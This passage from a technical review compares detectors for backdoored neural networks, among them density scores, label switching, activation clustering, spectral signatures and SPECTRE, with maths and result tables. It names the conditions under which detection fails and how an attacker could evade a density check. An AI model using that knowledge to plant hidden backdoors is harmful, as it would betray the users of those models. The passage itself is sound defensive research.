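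The comparison between the two attacks is also flawed because all trojaned inputs for a network end up in one class, whereas adversarial examples can end up in many. Classes differ in how tightly their clean samples cluster, so some of the gap may come from the choice of target class. Repeating the experiment with other target classes would show how much of the gap does.

### The watermark failure

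The two face backdoors use the same dataset, network design, target class and bandwidth. Changing the trigger from a square to a watermark lowered the AUC from 0.9964 to 0.7085. With the watermark, the clean photograph scored as more suspicious than the trojaned one in about 29% of clean–trojaned pairs, and the distributions of density scores for clean, adversarial and trojaned photographs nearly coincided.

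Jin and colleagues say the watermark is harder to detect because it covers the whole image. This describes the trigger but doesn't explain why the activation vectors would lie closer to clean ones. There are at least two possible explanations.

The trojaned photographs may actually lie among the target celebrity's clean ones, since training does not guarantee that the two are separated. A square in a corner leaves the face intact, so the last hidden layer may still carry traces of the original person. A watermark disturbs features everywhere and may leave fewer of those traces.

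Alternatively, the clean photographs may be the problem. With only about a dozen reference photographs per celebrity, a genuine photograph taken from an unusual angle can lie far from all of them and get a low density score. A trojaned input then has to lie even farther away to stand out, which may be true of inputs with the square but not of those with the watermark. A larger reference set would help distinguish the two explanations, because it should raise the AUC considerably if clean photographs are the problem and much less if the trojaned ones truly overlap with them.

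A trigger that covers the whole image is sometimes easier to detect. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, planted five backdoors in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that uses a phone screenshot and an instruction to decide where to tap. One trigger was a pattern of icons blended faintly over the entire screen. They measured the Mahalanobis distance of the model's last-layer activations from those on clean screens. A threshold that flagged about 5% of clean steps caught at least 98% of the triggered steps for every backdoor, including the blended one.

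With only 1% false positives allowed, the distance alone failed to detect a quite small trigger, an icon placed at a random position. The attacker had trained the model to tap the icon itself. The model also taps visible icons on clean screens, which may be why its activations stayed close to normal. The model and the distance measure differ from those in the face experiment, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a trigger's size determines whether it can be detected.

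### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Jin and colleagues tested two more detectors that compare activations with clean ones. One, local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around an input. The volume of a ball of radius $r$ in $m$ dimensions grows as $r^m$, so doubling the radius around a point takes in about twice as many neighbours if the data lie along a line, four times as many if they lie on a flat sheet, and more in higher dimensions. Ma and colleagues argue that a clean input lies on the thin surface formed by its class, where the count grows slowly. A perturbed input lies slightly off the surface and has neighbours from several parts of it, so the count grows faster.

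The estimate uses the distances $r_1(x) \le \dots \le r_k(x)$ from the input to its $k$ nearest reference points:

$$\text{estimated dimensionality of } x = \frac{k}{\log\dfrac{r_k(x)}{r_1(x)} + \dots + \log\dfrac{r_k(x)}{r_k(x)}}$$

If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. If they are at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 12.5, because the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the fourth. A high value is suspicious. Only the ratios between distances matter, so the estimate needs no bandwidth and does not change if all activations double.

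Points with the same kernel density can also differ in estimated dimensionality. In an example that Ma and colleagues constructed, a normal point and an adversarial one both had a kernel density of 0.92 and the same average distance to their neighbours, but the estimated dimensionality was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

Jin and colleagues took the neighbours from clean samples of the predicted class and used several of the last hidden layers instead of one. They set $k$ to 20 for MNIST, 30 for GTSRB and 10 for PubFig. Each PubFig celebrity had fewer than 20 reference photographs, so the ten nearest neighbours made up more than half of the class. The estimate was therefore barely local, which probably explains why it did worse on both face backdoors than on digits and traffic signs.

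### Following the predicted label from layer to layer

The remaining detector identifies which class an input resembles at each layer. Jin and colleagues adapted it from Katzir and Elovici's work on adversarial examples. A clean photograph should start to resemble its own class at some layer and continue to resemble it in later layers. A trojaned photograph should first resemble its true class, then the target class.

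To prepare the detector, the defender runs clean samples through the network and trains a small classifier on the activations of each layer. Jin and colleagues first compressed the activations to 100 numbers per layer, then let each classifier choose the label by a vote of the five nearest clean samples. Let $y_i$ be the label at layer $i$, and let $p_i$ be the share of clean samples whose label changes between layers $i-1$ and $i$. The score of a new input is

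$$LL(x) = \sum_i \begin{cases} \log(1-p_i) & \text{if } y_i = y_{i-1} \\ \log p_i & \text{if } y_i \neq y_{i-1} \end{cases}$$

and the detector flags the input if the score is below a threshold. This is the log probability of the input's sequence of switches, if switches at different layers are independent.

Suppose the labels of 30%, 10%, 5% and 2% of clean samples change at four successive steps. An input scores −0.53 if its label never changes, −1.38 if it changes only at the first step, and −4.43 if it changes only at the last. Late changes lower the score most because they are rarest among clean samples. If no clean sample's label changes at some step, $p_i$ is zero and any input whose label changes there scores minus infinity, so in practice $p_i$ needs a small minimum value.

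The AUCs for trojaned inputs were:

| Network and trigger | Kernel density | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Label switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white square | 0.9999 | 0.9670 | 0.9989 |
| GTSRB, white square | 0.9925 | 0.9925 | 0.9628 |
| PubFig, coloured square | 0.9964 | 0.8765 | 0.9492 |
| PubFig, watermark | 0.7085 | 0.7588 | 0.9572 |

Label switching did slightly better on the watermark than on the coloured square, so the trojaned photographs must have left a clear sign of tampering somewhere in the network, even though the density score barely detected one in the last hidden layer.

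Comparing an input with clean samples of every class may matter as much as the number of layers a detector uses. Like label switching, local intrinsic dimensionality used several layers, but it failed on the watermark, as the density score did. Both of these methods compare an input only with clean samples of the predicted class. Label switching also uses clean samples of the other classes, so it can detect that a photograph labelled as one celebrity looked like another a few layers earlier.

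*Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proposes a detector that fits a density model to the activations of a single deep layer for each class. It flags an input if the most likely class under these models differs from the predicted one. Unlike the plain density score, the detector also relies on an estimate of the trigger.

The setup of the face experiment also favours label switching. Jin and colleagues made the backdoored face networks by retraining only the last four layers of a clean network, and they tracked the labels over only the last five. The first of those five layers was not trained on poisoned images, so a trojaned photograph probably still resembled its original celebrity there. In that case, the switch to class 0 had to happen within the layers the detector monitored. An attacker who trained the whole network could move the switch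 to a layer before those five.

There is also conflicting evidence from NIC, a related method that checks whether classifiers attached to different layers agree on the label. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!*, found that it failed even against a BadNets backdoor. However, they had to rewrite NIC because the original code did not run, so the failure might come from their version.

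### Detection times

Jin and colleagues measured the average time per input in milliseconds, leaving out preparation:

| Network and trigger | Prediction alone | Kernel density | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Label switching | Model mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white square | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 230.1 |
| GTSRB, white square | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 10.4 | 245.7 |
| PubFig, coloured square | 7.1 | 40.2 | 206.1 | 49.7 | 431.4 |
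| PubFig, watermark | 7.8 | 40.6 | 198.3 | 51.1 | 436.5 |

On faces, the density check took more than five times as long as the prediction. Most of that time probably went into extracting the activations separately from the prediction, because the check itself needs too little arithmetic to explain the delay. The last hidden layer of VGG-16 has 4,096 neurons, so comparing a photograph with 20 reference photographs takes about 82,000 multiplications, whereas classifying it takes about 15 billion. Saving the activations during the prediction would avoid most of the extra time.

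### The attacks added in the journal version

Two of the attacks in *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* are backdoor attacks. The input-aware attack generates a different trigger for every image, and the hidden-trigger attack poisons the training set with images in which the trigger is invisible.

| Network and attack | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Kernel density AUC | Local intrinsic dimensionality AUC | Label switching AUC |
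|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, input-aware | 100% | 99.21% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.9002 |
| MNIST, hidden trigger | 78.37% | 98.30% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.7505 |
| GTSRB, input-aware | 89.88% | 97.01% | 0.9865 | 0.9935 | 0.9612 |
| GTSRB, hidden trigger | 89.74% | 96.57% | 0.9886 | 0.9998 | 0.9318 |
| PubFig, input-aware | 89.63% | 89.52% | 0.8473 | 0.9041 | 0.9347 |
| PubFig, hidden trigger | 80.31% | 35.63% | 0.7113 | 0.8726 | 0.7985 |

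The hidden-trigger face network deserves little weight because no buyer would accept it. It classifies only 35.63% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 95.56% for a clean network. The input-aware face network loses six percentage points of accuracy, which a buyer might notice.

These results make the watermark look less exceptional. Density scored at least 0.98 on all six digit and traffic-sign backdoors across the two versions of the study, but below 0.85 on every one of the four face backdoors except the coloured square. This favours the explanation that density works poorly on faces in general, perhaps for lack of reference photographs, over one specific to watermarks.

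Label switching was less reliable than it had appeared. It scored 0.7505 on the MNIST hidden-trigger attack, where kernel density scored 1.00, although it had done better than kernel density on the watermark. The two detectors miss different attacks, and the journal version lists combining several detectors as future work.

The AUCs come from ten backdoored networks, one for each combination of dataset and attack. Without repeated training runs, the results don't show how much the AUCs vary by chance. The attackers also didn't know about the detectors. An attacker who controls training could target the density score directly by adding a penalty for activation vectors that are far from those of clean samples in the target class. The journal version leaves such attacks to future work as well.

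Later researchers have often tested scores related to kernel density rather than kernel density itself. Kou and colleagues compared their detector with 13 others, including Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances but no kernel density estimate. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used a ratio of densities to search training data for poisoned images. It divided each image's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour by the same measurement for each of its neighbours, then averaged the ratios. This keeps an image in a naturally sparse region from looking suspicious merely because its neighbours are far away. A screener could apply the same correction to classes whose clean samples are spread unevenly, such as the celebrities in PubFig.

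## Finding poisoned training samples without a clean reference set

Every detector described so far compares an input with samples that the defender knows to be clean. A defender who gathered training data from the web, or paid strangers to label it, may have only a training set that an attacker has tampered with. Kernel density works badly on such a set. If 250 poisoned samples lie close together in the last hidden layer, each has 249 near neighbours and may get a higher density score than a clean sample at the edge of the class.

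Two methods from 2018 look for a second group within a class rather than for isolated points. Activation clustering splits each class in two and tests whether one part is poisoned. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which a class varies most and removes the samples that lie farthest along it. Both assume that the defender, not the attacker, trains the network.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues first train the network on the suspect data, poison included. They then treat each class separately, in four steps.

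1. Run every training sample of the class through the network and record its activation vector $\phi(x)$.
2. Reduce each vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible.
3. Split the reduced vectors into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments settle.
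4. Test whether either cluster is poison.

On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the two clusters matched the division into clean and poisoned samples for 99.97% of the data. The same procedure on raw pixels reached only 58.6%, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. On traffic signs and film reviews, the match was perfect. The traffic-sign tests used 15% and 33% poison because the network didn't learn the backdoor at 10% or less. None of these experiments shows how well the method works when much less of a class is poisoned, such as 2%.

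Chen and colleagues tested whether a class with a lot of natural variety would split along that variety instead of into poisoned and clean samples. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The clusters were still 99.9% correct. They attribute this to training, which requires the network to tell a 5 from the merged class but doesn't reward it for telling a 7 from an 8. In a plot of the activations, the poisoned samples lay close to clean samples of their true classes.

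### Deciding whether a cluster is poison

K-means returns two clusters for any class, clean or not, so the fourth step matters as much as the clustering. Chen and colleagues tried three tests.

The method that takes the least computation uses the size of the smaller cluster. Clean classes tended to split into two clusters of roughly equal size, while poisoned classes split into a large cluster of clean samples and a small cluster of poisoned ones.

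Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each sample, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the other cluster. The score is the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ over all samples. It is near 1 when the two clusters are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they are an arbitrary split of a single group.

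The most compute-intensive test removes a cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data, and uses it to classify the removed samples. The new network should classify most stop signs falsely labeled as speed limits as stop signs. The test divides the number of samples classified under their given label by the number classified under the most common other label, and a ratio below 1 indicates poison.

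| Class | State | Smaller cluster | Silhouette score | Retraining ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 4 | Poisoned | 15% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Digit 4 | Clean | 30% | 0.09 | 15.47 |
| Speed-limit signs | Poisoned | 15% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Speed-limit signs | Clean | 37% | 0.11 | 3.54 |
| Warning signs | Poisoned | 29% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Warning signs | Clean | 45% | 0.09 | 5.83 |

The silhouette score fails completely on the warning signs, about 30% of which were poisoned. The size test nearly fails too, because their poisoned cluster is about as large as the smaller cluster of clean 4s. Only the retraining ratio separates all the poisoned classes from all the clean ones by a wide margin, and Chen and colleagues recommend it. It requires another training run for each suspect cluster.

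A person can also inspect a cluster to see whether it is poisoned. The average image of a poisoned traffic-sign cluster showed a stop sign with a note on it. In the film reviews, the attacker's made-up signature topped the list of typical words in a cluster of 479 supposedly negative reviews, which also included "good" and "fun". Once the defender knows the true class of the poisoned samples, they can remove the backdoor by correcting the labels and training a little longer. On digits, this took 14 passes over the corrected samples, compared with 80 passes over the full data to retrain from scratch.

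### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, do without clusters. They also train on the suspect data and take one class at a time. If the class has $n$ samples, let $m$ be the mean of their activation vectors. Subtracting $m$ from every vector and stacking the results as rows gives a matrix, whose top right singular vector $v$ is the direction in which the class varies most. Each sample then gets the outlier score

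$$\tau_i = \big((\phi(x_i)-m)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, then removes 1.5 times that many, choosing the samples with the highest scores. The defender then trains a new network on the rest.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and activations from a block of layers slightly before the last hidden layer, where the method removed the most poison on average. In the eight highlighted attacks, the attacker added either 250 or 500 poisoned samples to the 5,000 clean ones of the target class. The method missed at most 7 of the 500, but as many as 57 of the 250. Even in that worst case, the retrained network gave the attacker's answer on only 2.0% of trojaned inputs, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the poison.

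The algorithm as written discards a lot of clean data, because the defender doesn't know the target class and must remove samples from every class. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 samples from each of the ten classes, 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is 7% of the clean training set. The retrained networks lost little accuracy, scoring between 92.2% and 93.0% on clean images.

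Poisoning changes a class's singular values, which measure how much the class varies along each direction. For clean birds, the largest was 1,194. After the attacker added aeroplanes labelled "bird", the largest was 1,613 and the second largest was 1,207. The poison had apparently created a new top direction, and the natural one had become the second.

### Why rare poison escapes

Whether the poison reaches the top depends on how much of it there is. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poison, the rest is clean, and the two group means are a distance $\Delta$ apart. The mean of the whole class lies between them, $\varepsilon\Delta$ from the clean mean and $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$ from the poisoned one. If each group has variance $s^2$ along the line joining the means, the variance of the whole class along that line is

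$$s^2 + (1-\varepsilon)(\varepsilon\Delta)^2 + \varepsilon\big((1-\varepsilon)\Delta\big)^2 = s^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$$

Suppose $\Delta = 6$ and $s^2 = 1$, so the poison lies six standard deviations from the clean mean. Suppose also that the class varies naturally, for example between close-up and distant photographs, with variance 2 along a direction perpendicular to the one from the clean mean to the poison.

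| Poison in the class | Variance along the gap | Top direction | Clean mean to class mean | Poisoned mean to class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.18 | Natural | 0.03 | 5.97 |
| 5% | 2.71 | Gap | 0.30 | 5.70 |
| 50% | 10.00 | Gap | 3.00 | 3.00 |

When 5% of the samples are poisoned, the top direction runs along the gap between the clean and poisoned groups, and the poisoned samples get by far the highest scores. At 0.5%, the groups are just as far apart, but the top direction is now the direction of natural variation, along which they look alike. The method then removes unusual clean photographs and leaves most of the poisoned samples in place. In this example, the top direction switches at 2.9%, or about 147 poisoned samples beside 5,000 clean ones.

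The score also fails at the other extreme, shown in the last row, where half the class is poison. The top direction is easy to find, but the clean and poisoned groups lie equally far from the class mean. Squaring the projection discards which side of the mean a sample is on, so the score can't separate the two groups.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method succeeds if $\Delta^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is below one half and $\sigma^2$ is at least the variance of either group in any direction. In the example $\sigma^2$ is 2, so at 5% poison the guarantee requires a gap $\Delta$ of at least 15.5, although a gap of 6 is enough in practice. The bound is conservative because the proof assumes almost nothing about the shape of the two groups. For the guarantee to still hold, poison that is 100 times rarer must lie 10 times as far away.

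Activation clustering has much the same weakness. K-means favours the split that most reduces the squared distances to the cluster centres. Separating the poison reduces them by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ per sample, which is 1.71 at 5% poisoning and 0.18 at 0.5%. Splitting normally distributed clean samples in half along a direction of variance 2 reduces them by $2 \times 2/\pi$, or 1.27. So at 0.5%, k-means favours splitting the clean samples over separating the poison.

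Attackers often need to poison only a small share of the training data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on models of program code succeeded every time with as little as 1% of the training data poisoned. Detection, however, depends on the poisoned share of the target class, which can be much higher. In a set with ten equal classes, relabelling 1% of all samples as one class makes about 9% of that class poisoned.

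### How SPECTRE recovers a weak signal

In the example with 0.5% poison, the variance along the gap direction was 1.18 instead of 1. A defender who knew the clean variance in every direction would notice the excess. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) estimates those clean variances from the poisoned data itself.

They use a robust covariance estimator, which repeatedly measures the spread of the data, discards samples that distort the measurement more than samples from a bell-shaped distribution plausibly would, and measures again. They then whiten the activations, which means rescaling them so that the estimated clean variance is 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance along the natural direction falls from 2 to 1, while the variance along the gap direction stays at 1.18 and is now the largest.

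Whitening with the ordinary covariance would shrink the 1.18 to 1 as well, leaving no direction standing out, because that covariance includes the poisoned samples. Hayase and colleagues removed none of 125 poisoned CIFAR-10 images without whitening, 51 with the ordinary covariance, and 124 with the robust one.

The main comparison used truck photographs, each with one altered pixel and the label "deer", alongside 5,000 clean photographs of deer. Each method removed 1.5 times as many samples as had been poisoned.

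| Poisoned samples | Attack success with no defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| 250 | 89.4% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 2 | 59 |

When 125 samples (2.4% of the class) were poisoned, the backdoor worked most of the time, and the spectral signatures method found none of the poisoned samples. Clustering did little better, even though Hayase and colleagues specified which of its two clusters contained more poisoned samples.

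The robust estimate needs far more samples than an ordinary covariance matrix does. A CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 samples and the layer used has 4,096 neurons, so SPECTRE first projects the activations onto far fewer directions. Too few directions may leave out the gap, but too many make the estimate unreliable, and chance variation then hides a weak signal. For instance, 5,000 samples with a true variance of 1 in each of 100 directions will by chance show a largest variance of about 1.3, so a variance of 1.18 would hardly stand out. SPECTRE tries a range of direction counts and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score.

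SPECTRE doesn't always work. Hayase and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten other pairs of classes and included a harder attack that divides the poison among three different pixels. SPECTRE removed only one of 125 poisoned samples when the attacker labelled dogs as cats, and none when the attacker labelled deer as cars. They suspect that the network merges the clean and poisoned samples at an earlier layer. If so, a better statistic at the later layer would not help, because the separation hypothesis fails there.

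### False alarms in a later comparison

Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *MDTD*, compared activation clustering and spectral signatures with detectors designed to screen inputs. They tested the methods on 30 backdoored image classifiers, one for each combination of six triggers and five datasets. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of the share of trojaned inputs it flagged and the share of clean inputs it did not flag. The score is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 if either share is close to 0.

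Spectral signatures scored between 0.299 and 0.323 on all 30 networks. Activation clustering never scored above 0.456 and scored almost zero in a few cases. Rajabi and colleagues attribute these low scores to high false positive rates. If a detector with a score of 0.31 catches every trojaned input, it must also flag about 82% of the clean ones.

Their own detector measures how much an input must change before the network's answer changes, assuming that trojaned inputs lie farther from the decision boundary. One version of it scored at least 0.7 on 29 of the 30 networks. On the remaining network, which used flower photographs with a white square as the trigger, it scored 0.08, below both older methods.

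These figures are weak evidence of how well the older methods clean a training set. Discarding 7% of the clean data barely harms a retrained network, whereas a screener that rejects 7% of legitimate inputs is a nuisance. The result for spectral signatures is also oddly stable across 30 networks with such different triggers. That probably reflects how many samples the method had to remove more than how well it ranked them.

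### Combining the two methods

Spectral signatures rank samples and activation clustering groups them, so it is natural to combine the two. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested the combination on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays labeled "normal" or "pneumonia".

The spectral part converts each outlier score into a percentile rank $\hat s_i$ within its class, from 0 to 1. The clustering part sets a flag $f_i$ to 1 for the samples in the smaller cluster and to 0 for the rest. A guard prevents k-means from accusing every clean class: if the smaller cluster holds more than 35% of the class, nobody in it gets a flag. The fused score is

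$$g_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\hat s_i + \tfrac{1}{2} f_i$$

Tamang used a white square as the trigger and trained five networks for each setting. In every poisoned setting, the attack succeeded on at least 91% of trojaned inputs on average.

| Dataset and share of training set poisoned | Poison in the target class | Spectral AUC | Clustering true positive rate | Fused AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 1% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
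| Chest X-rays, 5% | 16.2% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays, 10% | 28.0% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9.1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33.3% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50.0% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

Everything fails in the last row, where the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. Poisoning a tenth of the training set doubles the size of the target class, because CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes. If k-means correctly separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones, the smaller cluster holds about half the class, far above the 35% limit, and the guard suppresses the flag. Tamang confirmed that no sample in any class was flagged, but not how k-means had divided them.

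Tamang does not explain why the spectral score collapses. The likely reason is that at 50% poison, as in the earlier example, clean and poisoned samples lie equally far from the class mean. At 33%, the poisoned samples still lie twice as far from the mean as the clean ones. The spectral AUC on CIFAR-10 falls in the order this explanation predicts.

The decline on the chest X-rays comes instead from the use of percentile ranks. In a class that is 28% poison, even a perfect ranking gives the poisoned samples percentiles from 72 to 100, and the top 28% of the other, clean class get the same percentiles. Perfect rankings within the target class would produce AUCs of 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three poison rates. The measured values are almost identical, so the spectral scores had already separated the poison from the clean X-rays in its class. The flag improved the fused score mainly by identifying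 the target class.

Fusion has no demonstrated advantage over clustering alone. With 10% poison, clustering flagged 466 to 471 of the 471 poisoned X-rays in each of the five networks, with no false alarms. Treated as a score, the clustering flag has an AUC of about 0.998, compared with 0.996 for the fused score.

Tamang also tried a stricter rule that requires both a flag and a spectral rank in the top 10% of the class. In the one run reported in full, the rule caught 145 of 235 poisoned X-rays, while the flag alone caught them all. The target class had 1,449 samples, so the top 10% contained only about 145 and the rule could hardly have caught more.

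On clean CIFAR-10 data, the method flagged no samples for three of the five networks, but it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 for the other two. Tamang couldn't explain the difference. Each count could come from a single class of 5,000 whose smaller cluster fell below the 35% limit, at 34.6% and 30.0% of the class. Chen and colleagues had already seen clean digit classes split 30 to 70, so a 35% limit was likely to flag some clean classes. If that is what happened, a 25% limit would have avoided both false alarms, but it would probably also have suppressed the correct flags on the X-rays with 28% poison.

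## Adding a second check to a novelty score

A density score measures whether an input's activations are unusual. It does not measure how the rest of the network turns those activations into a label, although a backdoor may affect that step. In their 2020 paper, Fu and colleagues added a check on it.

The defence splits the backdoored network into a feature extractor and a decision function, runs clean validation images through the extractor, and uses the resulting features to build two detectors. The first is a novelty detector, which flags an input whose features don't resemble those of clean images. The second is a new classifier trained on the clean features and their correct labels. It flags an input if it assigns a different label from the backdoored network. The defence rejects the input if either detector flags it.

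### The local outlier factor

The novelty detector uses the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Let $u$ be the vector that describes the input, $N(u)$ its $k$ nearest reference points, and $r_k(v)$ the distance from a reference point $v$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. Then

$$\rho(u) = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\in N(u)} \max\{r_k(v),\, \lVert u-v\rVert\}\right]^{-1}, \qquad \mathrm{LOF}(u) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\in N(u)} \frac{\rho(v)}{\rho(u)}$$

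The density $\rho$ is one over an average distance. Taking the larger of the two distances keeps $\rho$ from becoming extremely large when an input nearly coincides with a reference point. An LOF near 1 means the input's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours', and a value well above 1 means the input is more isolated than its neighbours.

A kernel density estimate does not include such a comparison. Suppose one class has tightly packed reference points on a line and another has widely spaced ones. Each class gets a new input at a distance of 5 from its nearest reference point.

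| Reference points | Input | LOF with k = 2 | Density score with σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 3.67 | 0.206 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 35 | 1.17 | 0.092 |

The input at 8 is clearly out of place, but the input at 35 is not, because the points in its class are 10 apart. LOF correctly ranks the input at 8 as more anomalous, while the density score reverses the order because it applies the same bandwidth to both classes.

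LOF needs a neighbourhood size $k$ instead of a bandwidth. Huang and colleagues used a simpler ratio of this kind on image-and-text training data and found that detection stayed stable for $k$ between 16 and 256. Values this large are impossible with a small reference set. The face data of Fu and colleagues had nine validation images per person, so each image had only eight possible neighbours.

### What three norms leave out

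Fu and colleagues reduced each feature vector, which has 512 entries in the traffic-sign network, to three norms, which measure the vector's overall size. They then built one LOF detector per class on these norms. With three dimensions instead of 512, even a few reference points give a usable density.

Norms don't record which neurons are active. Common norms are the sum of the absolute values, the Euclidean length and the largest absolute value. The vectors (5, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 5, 0) have no active neuron in common, yet both have a sum of 6, a length of 5.1 and a largest value of 5. A detector that receives only these norms can't tell the vectors apart. It can still detect a change in total size or in how far a few neurons dominate, so a trigger that drives some neurons far beyond their clean range should stand out.

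The detector is even more lenient because it counts an input as novel only if every class's detector rejects it. A stop sign with a trigger may produce features about as large as those of a clean stop sign or some third sign, and either match is enough to pass. The density score uses only the predicted class. The lenient rule does reduce false alarms, because a clean image that looks odd for its own class may still fit another.

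### A classifier that has never seen the trigger

The second check covers inputs whose features look normal but whose label does not fit them. For traffic signs, the new classifier is a small network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Given a stop sign with a white square on it, the extractor produces features of both the sign and the square. The backdoored decision function has learned to associate the square with class 33. The new classifier did not see the square in training, so it has not learned this association and will probably output "stop".

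This reasoning fails if the extractor gives the trojaned image features that resemble those of the target class, because the new classifier works on the same features and will then give the same wrong answer. The survey of defences in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Fu, Sarmadi and colleagues, 2024) describes Kwon's method, which avoids this problem by training the second model from scratch. The method needs part of the original training data, relabelled by a human expert, which few defenders have.

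*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) proposes a related test for a whole model. The defender feeds random vectors into the decision function in place of image features and averages the probability of each class. If one class has an unusually high average, the defender concludes that the model is backdoored and that this class is the target. Like the new classifier, this test depends on the decision function containing some of the backdoor.

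### Which trigger each check catches

Fu and colleagues tested the combined defence on eleven backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs, small photographs and faces, and on a larger ImageNet classifier. They chose networks on which earlier defences fail. The table covers seven of these networks. For the last column, they added random noise to the validation images before training both detectors.

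| Dataset and trigger | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy with defence | Attack success before | Attack success with defence | Attack success with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, white square | 96.5% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| GTSRB, moving square | 95.1% | 92.7% | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, image filter | 94.7% | 93.6% | 90.2% | 69.6% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10, box and circle | 88.5% | 84.4% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
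| CIFAR-10, triangle and square | 88.3% | 84.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Faces, sunglasses | 97.7% | 88.0% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Faces, red lipstick | 97.1% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

The two checks contributed very unequally. In several cases the novelty detector missed about 100% of trojaned inputs, while the new classifier missed few. The norms of the inputs that the novelty detector missed must have fallen within the range of at least one clean class.

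The pattern reverses on the CIFAR-10 networks, whose backdoors respond only when two shapes appear together, such as a box and a circle. The novelty detector missed under 0.3% of the backdoored inputs, while the new classifier missed about 94%.

This is probably because of where Fu and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 networks. The new classifier takes 640 inputs, which matches the output of the last convolution, with ten channels (one per class) on an 8 by 8 grid. The original network only averages each channel over the grid to get the logits, so the class is in effect already determined at that point, whether or not the input triggered the backdoor. A new classifier trained on those numbers will predict the same class. A cut a few layers earlier might have given the second check more information. The complexity of the trigger may not be a factor.

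With an older defence that retrains only the last layer, the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time on the same box-and-circle network. That defence stopped the attack with the sunglasses trigger, but clean accuracy fell to 79.7%, compared with 88.0% for the combined defence.

Neither check works well against the image filter, which changes the colours of the whole traffic sign. Together they missed 78.89% of the filtered images, and the attack still succeeded on 69.6%, as the table shows. The backdoor failed on 9.7% of filtered images even without the checks, so the gap of about nine points probably consists of images that the network classified correctly despite the filter, and missing these did no harm.

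The noise lowered this figure to 7.8%. Noisier reference data should make a novelty detector more tolerant, so the improvement more likely comes from the new classifier. Training on noisy features may have helped it recognise signs under poor conditions, including a colour filter, and so disagree with the backdoored network more often. The noise also lowered clean accuracy by about four percentage points on both CIFAR-10 networks.

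Even without noise, the face classifiers lost around nine points or more. If a rejected clean photograph counts as an error, the defence rejected roughly one clean photograph in ten.

### Fewer clean images, or the wrong ones

How much the defence suffers from a smaller validation set depends on the network.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success with all validation data | With 75% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
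| GTSRB, white square | 1.5% | 10.3% | 20.7% |
| GTSRB, moving square | 0% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10, box and circle | 0% | 15.7% | 37.6% |
| Faces, sunglasses | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

With half of the GTSRB validation data, about 58 images per class, inputs with the white square got past the defense one time in five. Many defenders could not collect even that many images. On faces, the attack stayed blocked, but clean accuracy with the sunglasses backdoor fell from 88.0% to 76.4% because having less data led to more false alarms.

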